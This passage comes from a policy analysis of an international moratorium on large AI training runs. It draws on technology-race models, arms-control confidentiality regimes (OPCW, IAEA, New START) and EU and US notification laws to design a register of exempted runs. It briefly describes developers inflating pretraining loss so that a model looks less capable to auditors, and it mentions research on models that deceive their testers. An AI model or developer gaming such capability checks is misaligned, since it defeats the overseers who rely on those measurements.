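Publication moves the teams from the second row to the third, which makes bitter rivals more dangerous and milder ones less so. Armstrong and colleagues are best known for warning that information increases risk, but they also point out that it can reduce risk among milder rivals. The first row is the safest, but no register could produce it, because a company that has trained many models has a fair idea of its own capability.

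The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes strong assumptions: the slightest lead decides the race, there is only one prize, and the teams cannot negotiate. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach an agreement.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. A higher score only improves a state's chances, and a number called decisiveness determines by how much. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 65% chance if it is 6.

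They found that publicly known capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information was riskier once decisiveness passed 6. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting safety. States that can see they are evenly matched then become more careful fairly quickly, while a state that only suspects it is behind keeps taking risks.

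Extra effort probably becomes more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that capabilities should be public early in a race and private near the end.

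It is hard to say which stage AI has reached. When the authors wrote, they could still cite experts who thought world-transforming AI was decades away. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist thought a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. A government that believed this would probably behave as if the race were nearly over, which is when the authors think public information about capabilities is most dangerous.

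In one of their extensions, the losing state's work can also cause a disaster, and every state then invests less in safety because it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This matters for exemptions because several states might hold them at once, and an accident in any exempted run could harm the other states.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" is the best-known case of better information lowering an estimate of a rival's strength. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building its own. In 1961, helped by its first spy satellites, it learned that the Soviet Union had only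 four, compared with 40 American ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by revealing its true capabilities in a way the Americans could believe. But the United States kept building missiles after it discovered that its estimate of those capabilities was wrong, and four years later, in 1965, it had more than 1,000. Perhaps this was because the programme already had money and political support. To prevent this kind of overreaction, a register has to inform rivals before they commit themselves.

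Khrushchev's boast was also public, but it alarmed Washington because nobody could check it. A false entry in a register could alarm rivals for the same reason. A developer might exaggerate a run to impress investors, or a government might do so to deter a rival. The granting body would need to verify the entries before publishing them.

Accurate information could also provoke rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as the boast. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he now hurried it along. The first American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of public information speeding up a close race. They chose their historical cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it independently.

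### Openness as a military risk

The Soviet Union had a good reason to hide how few missiles it had, since a rival that knew might have been tempted to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each state is complying, but that the same monitoring may reveal where a state is weak or what an enemy should strike. If proving compliance takes more monitoring than a state can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even one that would benefit both sides. They find evidence of this in the Cold War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War.

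A register exposes much less than inspection. An inspector in a data centre may see the building's layout, its security and other work on the same chips, while a public entry might give only the holder, purpose, size and dates of a run. A state that already admits inspectors gives up little more security by publishing those facts, unless the entry includes an exact address or a purpose that reveals a military weakness.

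Each entry in a register is only a claim about a declared run, so a list will not satisfy a government that suspects a secret one. Publishing more fields would not solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the missing proof has to come from inspectors or intelligence. The register can make that proof easier to use, since a state that detects a large run can check whether it is exempt.

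### What a cap on training changes

In both race models, competitors choose how much safety to give up. Under a moratorium, inspectors would supervise each exempted run, so its owner could not easily reduce safety in response to news about a rival. The greater danger would be that a state trains in secret or leaves the agreement.

Adding a penalty for cheating to the model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of the incentives. Suppose the leader holds an exemption and inspectors keep it at full safety. A rival that complies gets 1 − e. A rival that overtakes with a secret run gets at most 1 − Δ. With probability p, other states catch the rival and stop its run, and it gets 1 − e minus a penalty, c. Cheating pays only if:

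(1 − p)(e − Δ) > p × c

With e = 1 and c = 0.5, a rival that trails by 0.3 will cheat unless the chance of detection is at least 58%, while a 29% chance is enough to deter a rival that trails by 0.8. The figures are illustrative, but they show why the kind of information published matters. A list of authorised runs can raise p by helping other states recognise an unauthorised one. Test scores from an exempted run reveal Δ, and if the gap is smaller than the rival had thought, cheating becomes more attractive.

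The information that reassures rivals is partly different from the information that provokes them. A government checking whether another state is complying needs to know what the granting body permitted and whether the run stayed within those limits. Judging who is ahead requires knowing how well the resulting model performs. A register could publish much of the first kind of information without the second, although rivals can infer some of a developer's progress from computation figures.

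Neither race model covers competition for exemptions. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China veto each other's requests. Either country might block the other's safety experiment until it received an exemption of the same size for itself, or the two might quietly approve each other's runs. Publication would not cause the blocking, because both governments would already see the confidential files, but it could make quiet mutual approval harder to hide from everyone else. Publication might also lead smaller states to ask for exemptions, although a public record of what others had to justify would help the granting body refuse weak requests.

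Sharing results might meet some of these demands. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, finds that a state that is behind can sometimes agree to give up one risky technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for being ahead are large, whether such a deal works depends on how far apart the two states are. Under a moratorium, the holder of a medical exemption could offer other states access to the finished diagnostic tool, which would give them less reason to ask for a run of their own. Sharing the results of a safety experiment would be harder, because they might also help others train more capable models.

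### The exchange of loss curves

In late 2026 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published figures for pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 90% gives 0.11. The tester then averages the losses over a whole text.

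On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the trend in the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The chart covered 13 models, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the trend gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

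Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, "responding in kind". It ran from the first Claude model in 2023 to the three unreleased models that reporters picked out, and came with capability scores.

Both companies withheld a good deal of information. OpenAI's chart did not show how much computation each model had used, which Raschka would have liked to see, and Anthropic gave only its upper limit for most of its 2026 models. The companies also used different test text and units. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan noted that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

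The units matter because a model predicts text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide words differently. Two models that each have a total loss of 1.4 on a word have predicted it equally well, but a model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.4 per token, while a model that splits it in two averages 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its figures look better than OpenAI's in a simple comparison. The exchange therefore revealed how fast each company was improving but gave little new information about which was ahead. In the race models, knowing the gap makes evenly matched rivals take more risks.

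Outsiders still drew conclusions that a competitor could use. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user combined the curve with public remarks by OpenAI staff and estimated that five or six months separated two of the company's main pretraining efforts. The user also thought METR's main chart was misleading. In the user's view, OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, so the sudden improvement was mostly catching up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it.

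This disagreement shows that if a register publishes a striking number without context, rivals can still assume the worst, which publication was supposed to prevent. A rival government that saw only a sevenfold acceleration might assume that OpenAI had made a major discovery and rush to match it, but it would have less reason to worry if it accepted the other explanation.

The exchange shows that a company can quickly follow a competitor's disclosure with its own. The first disclosure may not have caused the second, because Anthropic was also under other pressures. Its chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down, and on 30 November Mowshowitz publicly urged Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own figures. Both companies also had an interest in appearing responsible. A government that distrusted its rival might not respond with a disclosure of its own.

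There is also no evidence yet that the exchange changed how fast anyone trained. OpenAI has said in its newsletter that it is slowing the growth of some of its most advanced training runs, but it attributed this to what its own research suggested about future models, including their ability to do cybersecurity work. Any effect on other developers, particularly those in China, might take months to appear and would be hard to separate from other influences on their plans.

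### From shared measurements to shared limits

Pachocki published the curve partly to support a proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. None would cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Publication would then let each developer see how close the others were to the limit.

The main difficulty with a limit on loss is that reinforcement learning can improve a model while its loss stays about the same, as happened with the Claude Sonnet models. Lorica also points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Among models whose weights are free to download, Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open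 weight models improve 52%* that scores at a constant loss rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that it would.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but identify two further problems. First, a developer could inflate a model's loss to make it look less capable than it is. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on normal text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the code and data to catch subtler tricks. Second, developers could keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in place, which would allow very rapid progress if the limit were lifted or someone stole the discoveries.

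A moratorium with exemptions would have the same weakness, so the timing of disclosure matters. Early in a long moratorium, a rival that learned it was slightly behind could legally do little to catch up. Near the end, it might prepare to restart training as soon as the moratorium expired, or withdraw early to avoid falling further behind. Publishing test results from an exempted general-purpose model would be most provocative then.

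### When each effect is likely to prevail

Publication is most likely to calm a rival that would otherwise overestimate what an exempted run involves, provided that inspectors have checked the entry and the rival has not yet responded. It also works better if every state must publish the same facts. OpenAI had to decide alone whether to reveal its position before its competitors did. A register could remove the disadvantage of disclosing first by publishing comparable entries on the same day.

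Publication is most likely to provoke rivals when they are hostile to each other, nearly level, and a small lead seems likely to settle the outcome. The United States and China may nearly meet all three conditions. For general-purpose safety experiments, the body granting exemptions would therefore have good reason to publish what it permitted and whether the developer complied, but keep the model's scores confidential. Scores from a medical run would need less protection, since they reveal little about general capability.

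## Layers of confidentiality in arms control treaties

A granting body that keeps a model's test scores out of the public entry still has to decide who else may see them. Arms control treaties address the same problem for missile bases and chemical plants, usually by giving inspectors the most information, other governments less and the public least. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest parallel to a moratorium with exemptions, because it bans a class of poisons but lets states make small amounts of them.

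### Permitted production of banned poisons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 parties at the end of 2024. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. Schedule 1 of the Convention lists the most tightly controlled chemicals, including nerve agents and mustard gas. States still have reasons to make these chemicals, such as testing gas masks, and one of the mustards is also a cancer drug.

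The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces the rules in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may make or hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The rules then depend on where it makes them:

| Place of production | Yearly limit | Permitted purposes | Declared and inspected |
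|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | The state's one-tonne total | All four | Yes |
| One further facility | 10 kg | Protection | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | 10 kg each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Yes |
| Laboratories | Under 100 g each | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | No |

The small-scale facility's equipment is also limited. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels above five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines may not run continuously. Even a state that falsified its records would struggle to make a large stock there quickly. A limit on chips could similarly limit how fast an exempted training run could grow. A developer with 5,000 chips that needed 60 days to reach 10^25 FLOP would need another 60 days to double that amount, which would give inspectors time to notice.

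A state must describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before the facility starts work, giving its exact location, an equipment list and detailed diagrams. Planned changes need the same notice. At least 90 days before each year begins, the state declares what it expects to make, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it declares what it made, how it made it, what it used the chemicals for and who received any shipments. Inspectors can compare the plan with the outcome, and instruments monitor the site between visits.

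Both the sender and the recipient must report a shipment 30 days in advance, so each government's declaration is a check on the other's. The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state.

The laboratories are the weak point, because ten of them could together make almost a kilogram a year without declaring anything. The one-tonne ceiling covers their output too, but the OPCW has no routine way of adding it up. A moratorium that let small training runs go unreported would at least need to count all of one owner's runs together.

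### Who may read a chemical declaration

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General thinks a leak could harm that state or the treaty. The OPCW must still pass every state's initial and annual declarations to all the other parties. It may publish general information that the parties have approved, and information about a particular state if that state agrees.

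The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels. Information is "restricted" if its disclosure would be prejudicial to the treaty or to someone's interests, "protected" if disclosure would cause substantial damage, and "highly protected" if it would cause serious damage. Inspection reports would typically be protected, while site plans, samples and customer lists would be highly protected. A state chooses the level for the information it supplies. If it reveals something sensitive to an inspector without naming a level, the inspector must treat it as highly protected.

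A document's confidentiality level controls how recipients store and handle it, but does not take away anyone's right to receive it. If a government marked its annual declaration "highly protected", all the other parties would still get a copy. The policy also forbids states from using confidentiality to hide a violation. An AI agreement would need both rules. Without them, the holder of an exemption could keep an awkward fact from other governments by marking it secret.

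The policy does much less to ensure eventual disclosure. Classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to lift it. Even unclassified information can't be published until someone clears it for release. Under rules like these, a register of training runs would contain very little unless the agreement listed the facts to be published.

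OPCW staff may not disclose confidential information even after they leave, and sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its files. Inspectors may not record anything unrelated to compliance, and the most sensitive plans can stay locked at the site. Inspectors may also have to change their clothes, because dust on the fabric could reveal something about a plant's chemistry.

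An inspector of a training run would take secrets away mostly by remembering them. Few people can judge whether training code matches its stated purpose, and many of them have worked for an AI developer or will want to. A secrecy agreement would be hard to enforce against a former inspector who merely steered a new employer away from a failed approach. A ban on joining a competitor for a year or two would probably protect companies better, but it would make inspectors harder to recruit.

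When a state alleges a leak, the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must investigate. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles disputes that involve both a state and the OPCW. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its employees, so a company that lost a trade secret this way could not claim compensation from it. AI developers would probably want better terms before they opened their code to inspectors.

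The best-known leak concerned an investigation of a suspected attack rather than a permitted facility. In March 2019 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma a year earlier. Two months later an internal engineering assessment appeared online, questioning how the gas cylinders had got there. Investigators found in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General published the findings and said that the two had lacked much of the evidence. Russia and other critics kept citing the leaks as proof that the OPCW had suppressed dissent. The breach procedure was not designed to determine whether the original report was right.

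### What the public learns about chemical facilities

In its annual report on 2024, OPCW (2025) counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states and reported inspecting 11 of them. Seventeen states had declared 29 shipments of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023. Only the recipient had notified and declared one of these shipments, the kind of mismatch that double reporting should catch. The report does not name the sending or the receiving state.

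The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections across all types of chemical plant in 2024. It asked for further information in declarations after 108 of them, and 11 raised issues that needed more attention. The report leaves out the names here too. It is much more open about Syria. There, 19 of 26 questions about the government's declarations remained unresolved, and the Director-General judged that the original declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". The OPCW thus withholds names when mistakes are routine but makes serious doubts public, and a body supervising exempted training runs could do the same.

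The report also withholds the name of one of the eight states that once declared chemical weapons. It lists the other seven but, at the eighth's request, calls it only "a State Party". Analysts have long identified that state as South Korea, so the omission now conceals very little.

A short public list is more useful to outside readers. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) names the 24 states that had declared planned work at Schedule 1 facilities for 2026 and gives the date each one filed. It does not list sites, chemicals or amounts. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the 2 October 2025 deadline. Russia and Germany are not on the list, so if someone found that a Russian institute had made a kilogram of nerve agent in 2026, Russia could not easily explain it as declared production.

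Governments can choose to reveal more. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) locates Britain's small-scale facility at Porton Down, a military research site, and says that the OPCW inspected it in 2025. It also says that 11 organisations, two of which could produce Schedule 1 chemicals, received licences for them that year. Britain says it filed its 2026 plans on 20 August 2025, and the OPCW's list gives the same date. But neither document reveals how much nerve agent Porton Down made.

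### Nuclear, missile and biological data

Three other arrangements divide information differently:

| Arrangement | Who checks | What other parties see | What the public sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | Conclusions and reports on problem cases | Yearly conclusions | The safeguards agreement; summaries of material also need the state's consent |
| New START, while it operated | The United States and Russia inspected each other | Detailed data on each missile and bomber base | Three totals per country | The two governments together |
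| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Whatever each state files | Only what the filing state releases | Each state |

Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA sees the design of a state's nuclear facilities and its accounts of uranium and plutonium. It may share specific details with its board of 35 states where the board needs them. The public gets the agency's conclusion, which for some states is that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use and for others only that the declared material did. Readers can infer from the weaker conclusion that the agency could not rule out undeclared material, without learning anything about a particular plant.

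The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours of going to its board. States leak as well, and strict rules for inspectors would not have prevented one such leak in 2009, when the US government's printing office accidentally posted online a 266-page list of American civilian nuclear sites. Officials had prepared the list for the IAEA and marked it highly confidential.

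In 2015 the IAEA made a confidential arrangement with Iran for examining Parchin, a military site. The Associated Press published what it said was a draft, under which Iranians would take the samples. Critics said Iran would be inspecting itself. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, rejected this but said he was legally bound not to release the text. As with the Joint Commission's decisions on uranium and hot cells, secrecy meant that officials had to defend an arrangement they could not publish.

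The United States and Russia agreed on which data about their nuclear weapons to publish and which to keep confidential. Under START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, they exchanged figures every six months and released many of them, down to the number of missiles at each base, but kept site diagrams and exact coordinates private. Under New START, which followed in 2011, they published only three totals for each country while exchanging far more detail with each other. The public could still use those totals to check each country's declarations against the treaty's main limits. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420, against a limit of 1,550.

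In 2018, Russia disputed how the United States had reached its launcher limits, complaining that it could not confirm that the Americans had permanently disabled 56 submarine missile tubes and converted 41 bombers. Outsiders could read the complaint, but they had no access to the inspection data that might have shown who was right.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States published its own totals once more that spring, but Russia published none in return. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and no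 talks were under way. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported no progress by late September. In November, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of both countries and China agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That does not restore the exchange of data, and when only two governments hold the information, either can end the exchange for everyone.

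The Biological Weapons Convention leaves the most to each state's discretion. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and, later, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Members can read each other's declarations, and each state decides whether to make its own public. In recent years little more than half of the members have filed one. The convention has no inspectors, and nobody verifies the declarations.

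In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs. Officials said the work was defensive, but the United States had not included it in its declarations, which gave other governments reason to doubt its other declarations. Two decades later Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. A formal meeting of the treaty's members in 2022 ended without agreement, and the UN Security Council then rejected a Russian request for an investigation by three votes to two, with ten abstentions. Because the treaty's declarations were unverified, they could not show which side was right.

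### Three layers for exempted runs

The chemical treaty's three audiences would suit a register of exempted training runs, but the middle layer, which goes to every party, should contain less. The chemical declarations in that layer include production methods, which states can tolerate partly because nerve agents date from the 1930s and their chemistry is no longer much of a secret, whereas a new training method could give its developer a year's lead. Well over a hundred governments would read the summaries, so the granting body should also assume that some will leak, and leave out anything that would do serious harm if published.

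| Layer | Readers | Possible contents | Who can withhold a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public entry | Everyone | Responsible state, holder, broad purpose, range of FLOP, dates, whether inspectors found a violation | Nobody, once the agreement has fixed the list |
| Summary | All parties to the moratorium | Specific purpose, permitted and actual FLOP, why the run needs that much, changes to the plan, inspectors' findings | The granting body, on narrow grounds that it tells all parties |
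| Confidential file | Inspectors and the officials who decide | Exact site, code, training data, settings, test scores | The state and the developer choose how inspectors must handle it, but cannot refuse access to what proves compliance |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states set the secrecy level of their own information. For training runs, the agreement should fix the contents of the two outer layers in advance, because a developer and its government will often both want to disclose as little as possible. The developer and government could still decide how inspectors must handle the file. Code and data could stay on the developer's premises, much as chemical plans stay locked up at the plant, with inspectors taking away only their conclusions.

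There also needs to be a way to challenge the summary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can ask another to explain a doubtful matter, and the other must answer within ten days. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a site in another state. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. If the inspected state agrees, the requesting state may send an observer, who must keep the same secrets as the inspectors.

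### A suspicious outsider

Suppose a state with no veto over exemptions has waited months for permission to train a model of 3×10^24 FLOP that reads hospital scans, while an American company received permission within weeks for a 3×10^25 FLOP run for "medical technology". The public entries show roughly how much larger the American run is, but not why. The summary might explain that the run is for designing cancer drugs and give the company's reason for needing so much computation. The suspicious state's scientists could then judge whether that reason is plausible.

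If the government doubted this, it could ask for an explanation and then for an inspection limited to one question, such as whether the training data fit a drug-design model. The inspectors would answer yes or no, and the data would stay in the file. This could settle whether the American company was misusing its exemption, but not whether the granting body had treated the two applicants equally, because neither run contains evidence of how officials weighed the requests. An independent reviewer would have to read both files to judge that.

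### A military run

A defence ministry might ask to exempt a 10^25 FLOP run that trains a model to find weaknesses in the ministry's own networks. It could not reasonably keep the run's existence secret from other parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows work on protection against chemical weapons but requires states to declare and identify the facilities that produce Schedule 1 chemicals for it, and its confidentiality rules cover both military and civilian sites. The public entry could therefore list the purpose as "defence" and the compute as a range of FLOP, while the summary could list "network security" without naming the networks. Inside the data centre, the ministry could cover unrelated screens and equipment as long as inspectors could still check the run.

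The layers would work less well on the question rivals care about most, which is whether an exempted model could be used to attack them. A model that finds flaws in one country's networks can probably find them in another's. Nerve agent made for testing masks can also kill people, but the chemical treaty keeps the amounts too small to supply an army. No limit on FLOP separates defence from attack in the same way. Even if inspectors confirmed that the ministry had trained the model it described, a rival would still have reason to fear it. An agreement would have to restrict how the ministry used the model afterwards, or refuse such exemptions altogether.

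### Do the inner layers favour great powers?

A smaller state might object that layers of confidentiality let powerful states learn more than weaker ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would see everything, while most other parties would see very little. Even where all states have the same legal rights, powerful states can do more with the information they receive. At the end of 2024, only 25 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had a laboratory that the OPCW had approved for testing environmental samples. Few governments would be better at interpreting training code than at identifying traces of a nerve agent. States with spy satellites can also check a summary against their own images.

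Summaries narrow the gap because they let a government without satellites see that a run used three times its permitted FLOP. Challenge rights could narrow it further by letting a small state have expert inspectors investigate its own question. But by the end of 2024, no party to the chemical weapons treaty had ever requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to a public accusation, may expose the accuser's intelligence sources and invites retaliation, and small states are least able to bear these consequences.

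Private requests for clarification would be easier to make, and inspectors could reopen some files at random without anyone having to make an accusation. The agreement could also let a few states without a veto, chosen by lot each year, send experts to read confidential files at the developer's site. Companies and great powers would object that every extra reader could leak the contents. But letting three or four experts read a file without taking copies is much less risky than sending it to every government, and the experts could tell the other parties whether the summaries were accurate.

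## How EU, US and Californian rules keep AI notifications confidential

A body that granted exemptions for AI training would have to work alongside national laws on business secrets. The European Union and California already require developers to tell officials about their largest models, and the United States briefly did too. The confidentiality clauses in these laws limit what a government could pass on to a register, and companies would probably ask for similar clauses in a moratorium.

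Under all of these laws, officials learn much more than the public does. Most duties to publish also begin when a company releases a model rather than when it trains one. A safety experiment whose model is never released could therefore leave almost no public trace, even if it were one of the largest training runs in the world.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act uses training computation to decide which companies must notify. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks, like the model behind a chatbot) has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

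According to the text reproduced by another law firm, Hannes Snellman, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Developers plan their computation in advance, as the Act's preamble notes, so many will know long before training ends, and the EU can learn of a run while it is still under way. The notification must show that the model meets the threshold, usually with an estimate of its FLOP. Companies send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, at an email address given in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

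The AI Office can also ask for technical documentation, which covers the amount of computation, training time, main design choices and energy consumption. This is much of what a granting body would want in its confidential file.

The public gets far less information. *Article 52*, the EU's notification article, requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to intellectual property rights, confidential business information and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list and does not specify what it must include about each model, so a list of names alone would probably satisfy it. It is unclear whether the Commission had published a list by December 2026.

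Companies must also publish a summary of the data used to train any general-purpose model they put on the European market. Under the Commission's template, they list the main sources and the websites that supplied the most text, but give the total amount of data only in wide bands. Most of the large Western developers have also signed a code of practice under which they should publish a summary of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. None of these documents has to include a training run's FLOP or dates.

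The Act does not apply to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model only to study how it deceives its testers could reasonably argue that it had nothing to notify. Under a moratorium, such research would be one of the most likely reasons to request an exemption.

### What European officials may disclose

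Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects:

- trade secrets and other business information, including source code
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

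The first protection has limits, because Article 78 refers to the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits disclosure in some cases, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies, but it would be a poor rule for a register, because nobody could review an old exemption after officials had deleted its file.

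The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. The EU could therefore give a company's FLOP figure to another government's inspectors without making it public. Information shared this way could fill the confidential layers of a register, but not the public entry.

Companies and outsiders have different ways to challenge the Commission. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months. An outsider can request a document under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider a refusal,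 and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman. However, an outsider can only request a document they know or guess exists.

### A database with a closed section

The AI Act also creates a database of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It covers products for particular uses, regardless of the size of the training run behind them. The database is still a useful model because its designers had to decide how to register sensitive government uses.

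An ordinary public entry includes the provider, the system's name and intended purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, and the countries where it is available. If the system is for policing, migration, asylum or border control, the provider files the entry in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there omit the description of the system's data and logic, and the instructions for use.

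An entry in a closed section does not attract attention as a visible redaction would. But the public cannot tell how many entries the section holds, and the Act does not require the Commission to publish the number.

Defence ministries would be tempted to use a closed section for exempted training runs, and that section would be hard to supervise. A government could label a run as police or border research and hide even its existence from the public. The chemical weapons treaty's approach is better because all parties learn of every declared facility, including those that work on military protection.

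### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States came closest to collecting information about training runs themselves. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the federal government if they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe the training and its security, identify who held the weights, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power.

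In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Each quarter, a company would have had to declare any qualifying run it planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Officials would have had an advance plan for each run, much like the plan in a clinical-trial registry, but it would not have been published.

The reports were confidential because of the Defense Production Act, the Cold War law that the government used to demand them. If a company requests confidentiality under that law, officials may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. The company therefore does not have to prove that publication would hurt it.

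The department never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports. The episode still shows that a government can ask for a run's planned FLOP before it starts without first deciding what the public may see.

### Trade secrets and freedom of information

Under the Freedom of Information Act, a US federal agency must release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. The *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* contains the wording of two important exemptions. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person.

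The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and a trial judge found that the harm here would not be substantial.

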